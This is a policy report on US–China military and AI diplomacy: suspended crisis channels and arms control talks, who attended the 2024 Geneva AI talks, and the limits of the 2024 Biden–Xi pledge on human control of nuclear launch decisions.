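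Of the suspended talks, the MMCA meetings matter most for military AI. If software on an American destroyer mislabelled a Chinese ferry, these meetings would be the natural place for naval officers to review the incident.

China's list of cancelled channels did not include meetings between leaders or defence ministers. Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia later that month, but neither meeting restored the cancelled channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and the senior officers and officials then resumed contact one by one. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports an April 2024 call between US defence secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun.

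The defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, called the countermeasures "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" and a "necessary warning", according to the state-run China Daily. China was giving up something of value to both sides to make a point about Taiwan, and Wu did not say that the talks were useless.

### July 2024: the arms control consultations

The talks that China suspended in 2024 had barely begun. On 6 November 2023, Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, met Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, in Washington. They discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear security and export controls, among other subjects, according to the ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). The American side asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to discuss practical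 ways of reducing risk, including in outer space. The title of Marianas Variety's *US says China reveals little in arms control talks* reflects American disappointment.

Nine days later Biden and Xi agreed to continue consultations on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. There was no second round of talks. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, criticised American arms sales to Taiwan and said China had decided to "hold off discussion" of another round. He said China was ready to keep communicating if the United States respected China's "core interests" and created the "necessary conditions".

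Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four sales that Washington had approved since the November meeting:

- $300 million of military electronics and support in December 2023
- $75 million of the same in February 2024
- $300 million of F-16 parts on 5 June
- $360 million of drones and loitering munitions on 18 June

They come to just over $1 billion. Congress had also set aside $2 billion in April to help Taiwan pay for weapons.

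Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the arms control talks. In June, weeks before Lin mentioned Taiwan, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that China had already declined to schedule another meeting and had given no "substantive response" to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risk. China could have been objecting privately to the earlier sales, so the timing does not prove that it had other reasons. But the United States was asking for transparency about an arsenal that China was expanding and had long kept secret, which gave Chinese officials a reason to avoid the talks regardless of arms sales to Taiwan.

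The 2024 suspension was much narrower than the 2022 cancellations. The defence policy talks and the first call between theatre commanders took place in September 2024, two months after Lin's announcement. But in November, Dong Jun declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, citing arms sales. This was the first break in high-level military talks in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). A senior American defence official doubted that the reason was sincere, noting that China had previously blamed sanctions, the 2023 spy balloon crisis and Pelosi's visit.

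### Why China withholds talks

Shattuck explains the 2022 cancellations as "linkage", or making progress on one issue depend on another. The 2024 suspension fits this pattern, since Lin tied arms control talks to arms sales. China can use talks this way because it believes that Washington wants them more. If a year of talks were worth 10 points to the United States and 3 to China, suspending them would lose the United States 10 points and China only 3. China would not have to risk a war or damage its own trade, and it could later offer to resume the talks as a concession.

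However, the threat of suspending talks deters only decisions that matter less to Washington than the talks do. If Washington values an arms sale more, it will make the sale and accept the suspension. A suspension can also penalize an administration for decisions it does not fully control. Biden could not forbid the Speaker of the House to travel to Taiwan, and a 1979 law directs the United States to make defensive weapons available to the island.

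American officials generally argue that safety channels should continue during disputes because the two sides need them most then. In July 2024, State Department spokesman Matthew Miller said that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability". Robertson found that American officials admit the military meetings accomplish little, but still think the two most powerful militaries should speak regularly.

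Chinese officials and scholars have often replied that crisis channels make it easier for the United States to take risks. Because a reliable hotline makes a collision less likely to escalate, the Pentagon may feel free to send more ships and aircraft to patrol near China's coast. China would then be helping to make safer the operations it wants to stop. Some of the Chinese observers whom China Daily (2022) quoted after the Pelosi visit accepted that the cancellations had made conflict more likely, but held the United States "fully responsible".

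The 2022 cancellations do not support the seat-belt argument well, although the argument is logical. American forces kept operating near China without the channels, and according to Robertson, Chinese forces grew more aggressive towards them. The dangerous interceptions stopped after Xi's 2023 summit with Biden, at about the time the talks resumed. The summit may explain the improvement better than the talks do, but there is no sign that suspending the talks made either side more careful.

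The United States has not always followed its own principle either. It broke off talks on nuclear stability with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. During the Cold War, President Nixon threatened to cancel a summit with the Soviet Union to make it limit its support for North Vietnam. Shattuck prefers the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, who in the 1980s separated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles from a wider arms control package, which made agreement possible. He wants Beijing to separate talks on nuclear risk and AI from the dispute over Taiwan. That would make both countries safer, but he does not explain what China would receive for giving up the leverage. Chinese leaders rank Taiwan above almost every other issue they discuss with Washington.

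### Whether the penalty has worked

American arms sales did not fall after the July 2024 suspension. In late October Washington approved sales of radars worth up to $828 million and air defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion. Together these were worth nearly twice as much as the four sales that preceded Lin's announcement. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced further sales worth more than $10 billion.

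Visits to Taiwan also continued, with another congressional delegation arriving in Taipei less than two weeks after Pelosi left. Her successor as Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of travelling to the island, perhaps partly because of China's reaction to Pelosi's visit. But China's missile launches were probably a stronger deterrent than the cancelled meetings.

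The best evidence that Chinese pressure works is the pause in a US arms package for Taiwan in 2026. Congress informally cleared the package, worth about $14 billion, in January, and the United States paused it after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, according to Wu's *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (2026). The administration says it needs the munitions for the war with Iran. But Trump has called the arms sales a "very good negotiating chip", and Beijing sees the delay as proof of its influence over the timing, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026).

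Even so, the suspended arms control talks probably had little to do with the pause in arms sales. It came while the military channels were open and Trump was preparing for more summits and a trade deal. He seems to have wanted Xi's cooperation on those, and nobody in the administration has suggested that it was holding back weapons to revive the 2023 consultations. Sales were also interrupted three times between 2005 and 2015. China's influence over arms sales therefore seems to depend more on what an American president wants from the whole relationship than on whether particular talks have been suspended.

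### The nuclear statement during the suspension

China had been refusing to hold arms control talks for four months over US arms sales to Taiwan when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington had approved nearly $2 billion of radars and air defences for Taiwan only a few weeks earlier. If China had treated arms sales as a reason to reject all arms control cooperation, it would have refused to join the affirmation.

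China has not explained the exception, but the two cases differed in several ways. Lin had suspended only the channel between the foreign ministry and the State Department, and had not ruled out other communication. The Lima statement came from the leaders, and Xi can exempt anything from a policy of linkage. The statement also required much less of China, which did not have to disclose any figures or hold another meeting. The consultations would have brought more questions about the size and purpose of its nuclear forces.

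Dong refused to meet Austin in Laos only days after the Lima meeting. China was willing to agree on a principle for AI and nuclear weapons while it punished Washington by withholding an ordinary conversation between defence ministers. This suggests that Taiwan is less of an obstacle to shared principles than to the repeated official contact that would put them into practice.

### The channels in late 2026

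Military contacts were better in late 2026 than at most times since Pelosi's visit. When Xi visited the United States in September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The governments separately agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

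The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group then met for the fourth time, in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's international cooperation office led the Chinese. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global Times (2026), stressed avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Neither side announced that the memorandum was finished, and neither mentioned AI.

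Two weeks later, naval officers met in Shanghai for the annual MMCA session. They reviewed how well the two forces had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and exchanged ideas for the 2027 working group, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). An earlier round took place in Hawaii in May. The head of an American committee on relations with China said in November that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the commander of American forces in the Pacific might visit China, the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported. No Pacific commander has visited since 2015.

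At a summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi also publicly called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms and for open channels at all levels, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). This suggests that China does not object to crisis channels in principle. But China also valued the MMCA before August 2022, so Xi's endorsement does not mean that China would keep the channels open during the next dispute over Taiwan.

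Arms control talks have made less progress. In Shenzhen, the three leaders promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026), but they gave no date or agenda. According to Sputnik, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the next day that the summit could be a starting point but that there were no grounds for expecting formal two-way or three-way talks soon.

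China's conditions have changed little since 2024. In October 2026 its embassy in Washington said arms control talks were possible if the United States created the right conditions and respected China's key interests, Sputnik reported. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that in Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals. This may be a sign of movement, but it does not necessarily mean China has dropped the demand, and Trump said that China was still asking for large American reductions.

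Less formal contacts have continued. Chinese and American officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss an American allegation that China had conducted a small nuclear test in 2020. In October, officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also met in New York, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it. Outside government, former American officials and experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental or mistaken nuclear use. NTI (2026) announced the meeting in November. China is evidently willing to discuss nuclear risk in settings where it makes no commitment and can deny the details.

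### What this means for a regular exchange on testing

A regular exchange on testing military AI would be an easy target the next time Beijing suspends talks over Taiwan. Shattuck already thinks the new AI talks are at "immense risk" if Washington acts in support of Taiwan, and the Trump administration has made clear its interest in them. The delayed arms package adds to the danger. The German Marshall Fund expects Beijing to be angrier the longer the United States waits to release it, so an exchange that began in 2027 could face its first crisis almost immediately.

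Long gaps would especially damage this kind of exchange. The rules for how ships should pass each other are still valid after two years without a meeting, but a description of how a navy tests its ship-recognition software may not be, because the navy could have retrained the software several times and changed the tests. After a gap as long as the one between 2022 and 2024, the two sides might have to start again, and officers who relied on the old information could be worse off than if they had none.

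The arms control consultations look like the worst channel for the exchange, since China let them lapse after one meeting and has not revived them in three years. The MMCA has a better record. It survived the 2024 suspension and already brings serving officers together every year to review how both sides have followed a set of safety rules, and its members are choosing topics for 2027. It deals only with encounters at sea and in the air, though, so it would suit a discussion of ship-recognition software or drone ships but not nuclear early warning.

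The two militaries could also make the exchange less dependent on meetings. Each could publish its general testing rules or send updates through a contact point on fixed dates, and both could agree in advance that the updates would continue even if a meeting were cancelled. China could still break that agreement, but only by taking a separate and more visible step.

Talks would be best protected from suspension if China had more to lose by suspending them. Chinese engineers complain that they lack test standards, so Beijing would lose more by suspending an exchange that gave them useful ones than by suspending a meeting at which Americans mainly asked for transparency. Washington would then have to decide how much to teach a rival about making weapons work.

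## The Geneva AI talks of May 2024 and who represented China

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government sent diplomats and civilian officials, and neither listed anyone from its armed forces. The talks produced no agreement, and more than two years passed before the next round.

### How the talks came about

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks in November 2023 at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists the talks as one of the summit's three main agreements, alongside reopening military contacts and working to stop Chinese exports of fentanyl ingredients. Before the summit, there were rumours that Biden would announce a ban on AI in some weapons, including nuclear warheads, but The Washington Times (2024) noted on the eve of the Geneva talks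 that no such deal had emerged.

The two governments knew little about each other's approach to AI. Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* quotes Sheehan as saying in February 2024 that neither side was likely to "fundamentally understand" the standards, testing and certification systems the other was developing. China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also had no clear American counterpart.

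The two governments' announcements before the meeting differed. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) gave the subject as the risks of "advanced AI systems". Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry added global governance and "other issues of respective concern". That phrase left room for Chinese complaints about export controls on chips. Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) reported that an American official had already called technology protection policies "not up for negotiation". American officials also ruled out joint research.

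### Who attended

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North American and Oceanian department | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department |
| Other bodies listed | Science ministry; industry ministry; National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency); Cyberspace Administration; Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission (a party body) | Commerce Department |
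| Military or defence officials listed | None | None |

Zhuang, Han and Sim named the same leaders in *China-US artificial intelligence talks ‘deep, professional and constructive’*. The White House introduced its list of Chinese bodies with "including", so the list might be incomplete. But the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs translated, lists the same six. For the American side, it lists only the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

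The PLA, China's defence ministry and the Pentagon therefore very likely did not take part. The documents cannot quite prove this, because they would not show an officer on loan to one of the listed bodies.

### The two readouts compared

The Chinese wording below comes from the English version in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
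|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Matters discussed | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, and AI's part in economic and social development |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy, with benefits for rich and poor countries | Centred on people; beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | Continue to build a global consensus | Agree on a framework and standards, with the UN as the main channel |
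| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in the field of AI |
| Shared view | None stated | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |
| Weapons, nuclear command or military testing | Nothing | Nothing |

The two governments agreed that the meeting was worthwhile, but on little else. American officials had said beforehand that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety", but neither readout includes a definition that clarifies whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security".

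The American complaint about misuse may have included the PLA's use of AI. Before the talks, a senior official told reporters that the delegation would raise China's rapid deployment of AI in its military and security services, according to Radio Free Asia. But Geopolitechs took "misuse" to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Brookings later described the whole meeting as focused on military applications, but neither readout supports that description.

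### What happened in the room

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on accounts from four people who attended the talks, reports that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese officials also proposed joint research and development. Washington had already refused both joint research and concessions on export controls.

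Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese were sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that they were less convinced than Americans that human-level AI was coming, so the extreme risks seemed "a bit abstract" to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in human-level AI or as unaware of its dangers as it claimed.

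Military AI would have been a more concrete subject for the talks. Chinese officers were already writing about sensors that confuse civilian ships with warships. Three months later, Yeo and Jeong argued in The Diplomat's *Navigating AI Competition* that the talks should turn from hypothetical superhuman systems to the military AI both countries were already using.

Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks failed because Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Three of the six Chinese bodies listed deal with science, industry or the internet, which complicates this account a little. But those bodies may have sent staff who handle foreign relations, and the lists do not name the attendees.

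### Why it matters who represents China

Yang Tao could have told the Americans in Geneva that China's official policy is to keep its weapons under human control. But the foreign ministry doesn't run military AI programmes, so he probably would not have known, for example, whether the Chinese navy retests its ship-recognition software every time engineers retrain it, and he could not have ordered the navy to tell him.

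The American delegation had a similar problem. Without the Pentagon, it could describe published policy but not offer to exchange unpublished testing rules. Washington had also limited the agenda to advanced AI systems, and there is no public evidence that it asked for Chinese military officers to attend. The Geneva talks were therefore a poor gauge of whether China would discuss test and evaluation (T&E).

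### Explanations for the PLA's absence

China has not publicly explained why the PLA stayed away, so the explanations rest on circumstantial evidence.

Because the party commands the PLA, officers needed permission from above to join the delegation, and a foreign ministry department could not simply add them. But Xi could have sent them, and Chinese defence officials had visited the Pentagon for policy talks in January 2024. Party command therefore does not explain why the PLA did not get permission to attend.

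Secrecy is a plausible reason for withholding that permission. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control depends on. An officer in Geneva might have been asked about particular weapons, whereas a diplomat could honestly say that he did not know. But an officer could also have refused to answer, as officers in military talks presumably often do.

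The PLA may also have feared exposing weakness, since a detailed discussion of testing could have revealed the gaps in data and standards that Chinese engineers complain about. The Los Angeles Times, however, describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind in order to win concessions. China can claim to be behind and still hide specific weaknesses, because saying that it lags in AI reveals much less than showing the conditions in which a particular system fails.

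The documents best support the explanation that China wanted to keep the talks civilian and tie them to technology controls. Its delegation included the bodies responsible for economic planning, science and industry, and China complained about American restrictions in its readout. The United States intended its chip controls partly to hold back the PLA, so bringing a PLA officer to the talks would not have helped Chinese officials argue for lifting them. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Han that limits on AI in nuclear weapons had support among Chinese policy experts but were "politically unappealing" to the leadership.

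Upheaval in the high command is a weaker explanation for the PLA's absence from Geneva. China had dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, in October 2023, and officers may have been unusually cautious afterwards. But the two countries' top generals spoke by telephone that December, and the Pentagon meeting followed in January. The removals from the Central Military Commission in 2026 came too late to explain the absence, though they would make it harder to bring the PLA into talks now.

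### Whether foreign ministry leadership is normal

China's foreign ministry usually leads on arms control, so its role in Geneva does not necessarily mean that the PLA was unwilling to talk. The ministry had also led the nuclear consultations with the United States in November 2023. It leads such talks with friendly countries too, as when Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin co-chaired talks on strategic stability with Russia in February 2026, according to the ministry's *China and Russia Hold a New Round of Consultation on Strategic Stability* (2026).

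The defence ministry also seems to share the policy expressed in the foreign ministry's statements. Two weeks after the Woodside summit, a reporter asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, about a possible agreement with Washington on military AI. According to the ministry's transcript, he called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" and human control over the relevant weapons, as China's diplomats do. He added that China was ready to strengthen exchanges and cooperation with "different parties" on rules for military AI. Wu did not rule out cooperation with the United States, but he did not offer to send anyone to meet its officials.

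China's consultations with Russia are a useful comparison because distrust of Washington cannot explain who attends them. The two countries discussed military AI in Beijing on 1 February 2024, three and a half months before the Geneva talks. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024) calls the format "inter-agency" and reports that the two sides discussed their doctrines. It does not name the agencies, so it is unclear whether PLA officers attended. The Chinese statement omitted the word "military" and listed the subjects as outer space security, biosecurity and AI, according to South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*.

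Russia and China met again in Moscow on 20 November 2025. Konstantin Vorontsov and Li Chijiang, deputy heads of their foreign ministries' arms control departments, led the talks, according to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*. TASS does not list the other delegates. Li led China's delegation at the summit in A Coruña a few months later.

These meetings support the view that foreign ministry leadership is normal. China also sent a diplomat to lead its talks with Russia on military AI, so sending one to lead the talks with the United States was hardly a snub. There is also no sign that Russia learned how the PLA tests its systems. Both Russian accounts emphasise coordination in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which diplomats can do without test data.

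China's arms control department handled its talks with Russia, but its North American department handled the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs, whose author once practised international law, concluded that Beijing saw the Geneva talks mainly as part of its relations with Washington and treated AI safety as secondary. China may also have chosen the North American department because the talks were about AI in general. An American proposal to discuss military AI might well go to Li's department, whose diplomats know the subject but would still need the PLA's permission to discuss its tests.

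### What a delegation would need to discuss testing

A Chinese delegation able to discuss test and evaluation would first need written authority from the Central Military Commission stating what it could disclose. It would need engineers who run the trials and officers who use the systems, because the officers know how crews react when a system labels something incorrectly. Diplomats would still be useful for agreeing on wording and for distinguishing the two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". The United States would have to send Pentagon staff with matching jobs. Otherwise the delegations would be mismatched again, as they were in Geneva, but this time the American side would lack the relevant experts.

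The two sides would also have to agree in advance on what to withhold. For civilian models, Singer suggests that each country could explain how it organises a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but keep secret the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data. For ship-recognition software, the navies could compare their methods for deciding how many foggy images a trial requires without revealing which ships the software gets wrong.

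China-US Focus suggested in June 2024 that later rounds might include defence departments. That would make it possible to discuss testing, but it could also make the talks more fragile. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, Kimmel writes, the PLA did not connect a hotline call from Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, to his counterpart. A separate working group on testing could allow the wider AI dialogue to continue if military officers stopped attending.

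In the meantime, unofficial talks can address some of the same issues. Chinese and American experts with close government ties met in Thailand the week of the Geneva meeting for a more detailed exchange on AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

### Why no second round followed for two years

China did not openly refuse another round of AI talks. In late August 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, met Sullivan near Beijing. *Readouts of Wang Yi* (Zichen, 2024) reproduces both governments' accounts of the meeting. The Chinese account records an agreement to hold the second round "at an appropriate time", while the American one mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. China had suspended the nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan six weeks earlier, so it apparently kept the AI dialogue separate from that dispute.

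The phrase "an appropriate time" set no date, and Beijing did not seem to be in a hurry. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang accepted the need for cooperation but saw it as a long-term process and felt much less urgency than the Americans did. The Geneva talks had also given neither side much reason to meet again soon. China had obtained no relief from export controls, and Sullivan wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting had no significant results, although it did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

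After the American election of November 2024, the main obstacle was probably in Washington. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue them but found it "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. There is little sign that Beijing publicly pressed for a meeting. But the gap in talks is only weak evidence of Chinese unwillingness, because the American government did not want them for most of that time.

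In the spring of 2026, both governments became more interested in talks when they were alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an AI dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trade officials led the talks that followed.

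## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks ended without an agreement, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The agreement is one sentence long and includes no procedure for carrying it out. It clearly covers only one of the several steps between a warning of attack and a launch, the decision to use the weapons.

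### The wording

Each government published its own summary of the meeting, and Biden and Xi did not sign a joint text. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson released an overview the next day. The American wording below comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese wording comes from Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

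| Point | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese overview, next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "Affirmed" | "Stressed" | "Affirmed" |
| International cooperation and AI for good | Included | Included | Included |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and making AI safer | Included | Omitted | Included |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Omitted | Consider the risks seriously and adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

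China therefore confirmed all four points, but it left the general one about military AI out of its most authoritative document. Beijing seems unlikely to have objected to that sentence, since its defence ministry's spokesman had used the same words a year earlier, calling for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

The nuclear clause in the Chinese-language readout, by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, is slightly ambiguous. The clause (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定) can mean keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, or keeping to a decision that humans control their use. China's official English translation uses the first meaning, which matches the American text. In all of these readouts, the nuclear clause does not mention AI, although the surrounding text is about AI. Only a short English item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international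 AI cooperation* (2024), has the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

### More than a year of negotiation

China had suggested discussing AI with the other nuclear powers before the United States asked it for a pledge. The Japan Times (2022) reported that in January 2022 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty discuss AI, outer space and missile defence as well as nuclear weapons.

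That August, at a conference on the treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In 2023 Sullivan suggested that the nuclear powers require "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported.

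Experts thought Biden and Xi might agree on human control of nuclear weapons at their Woodside summit in November 2023. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), the former American official Joe Wang predicted that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". But the summit produced neither an agreement nor formal talks on the subject. Sullivan was to keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western declarations, according to Torode's *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024). Four months later China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's document, which repeated the 2022 pledge almost word for word.

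China has not explained why it held back for so long. The existing Western pledge probably made agreement harder, because repeating it after Dean's appeal would have looked like accepting an American text under American pressure. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The United States also had little to offer in return, since it had already made the promise unilaterally.

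Sullivan wrote in 2026 that Russia was another obstacle because it had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and an agreement with Washington would have exposed a difference between Moscow and Beijing. He wrote that this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and concluded that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gave a simpler reason after the Seoul summit, saying that China was being "extremely cautious" about specific commitments that might "tie its hands". APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes his remarks.

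A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position since Seoul. He said he could not speak for Beijing, and added only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." The sentence agreed in Lima is much narrower than the Seoul clause, so China may not have changed its position on the broader text.

The timing may also have helped bring about the agreement. Donald Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier, and both readouts stressed stability. The Chinese overview mentions Xi's readiness to work with Biden "and his successor", so the agreement may have been partly a friendly signal to the next administration.

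### From a warning signal to a launch

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. The World Economic Forum (2018) retold his story in an article about a RAND paper on AI and nuclear war. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the paper, warned that even "relatively simple" things can "lead us to some dangerous places".

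Suppose that a similar reflection reached a warning centre today, and that the centre used AI throughout.

| Step | What happens in the false alarm | Does the Lima statement require human control? | Does the 2022 Western pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software labels the bright spots as missile launches | No | Yes, if the step is critical to informing the decision |
| Assessment | A second program compares the satellite data with radar and reports a probable attack | No | Yes |
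| Recommendation | A planning tool lists possible responses and the minutes left for each | No | Yes |
| Decision | The leader decides whether to launch | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission | The system authenticates the order and sends it to the missile crews | Unclear | Yes, because this is part of executing the decision |

Petrov's job was to assess warnings. He had no authority to launch weapons, but he stopped a false warning from going further. A country that replaced him with software would still comply with the Lima statement, as long as its leader made the final decision. The leader would then have a few minutes to question a warning that no human had checked.

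The 2022 pledge would keep a person in Petrov's role, but it would not ban AI from any of the steps. Software could still label the bright spots, as long as people still controlled how the warning reached the leader. Many specialists want AI to have some role. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance and operational planning among AI's possible benefits, and the head of American nuclear forces has talked about using it to collect and process data faster.

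It is unclear whether the Lima agreement covers the transmission of a launch order, because people disagree about where a decision ends. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, takes the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. That rule is broader than the one the presidents stated. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight, so the agreement's scope depends largely on how each nuclear power describes its own decision process.

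The word "control" is vague too. The Pentagon distinguishes a person "in the loop", who has to approve an action, from one "on the loop", who can only stop it. If a leader were only on the loop, missiles would launch unless the leader cancelled the order in time. A government could call that human control, and the Lima sentence does not rule it out. The sentence also does not rule out a leader deciding years in advance to let a machine retaliate automatically if the leadership is killed.

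The statement also does not cover AI that attacks nuclear command networks from outside. In September 2026, Chinese and American security experts warned that an AI system interfering with such a network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Nor does the statement restrict the American surveillance that Chinese strategists fear could find their missile launchers.

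### Whether the pledge constrains anyone

Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the agreement a "big victory" for Biden. The agreement does rule out one arrangement, a machine deciding on nuclear war entirely by itself. A later Chinese or American leader who wanted such a machine would have to break a public promise to the other country.

Neither government seems to have wanted to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no "imminent risk" of anyone doing so. The statement repeated US policy in a narrower form, but it was newer for China. The Arms Control Association lists no earlier Chinese commitment on AI and nuclear decisions, and China's previous statements had been about "relevant" weapon systems in general. So Washington learned something about Chinese policy from the pledge, even if it did not change what the PLA was building.

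Outsiders cannot easily check whether either country is following the statement. Sullivan wrote that counting missiles is very different from "counting algorithms."

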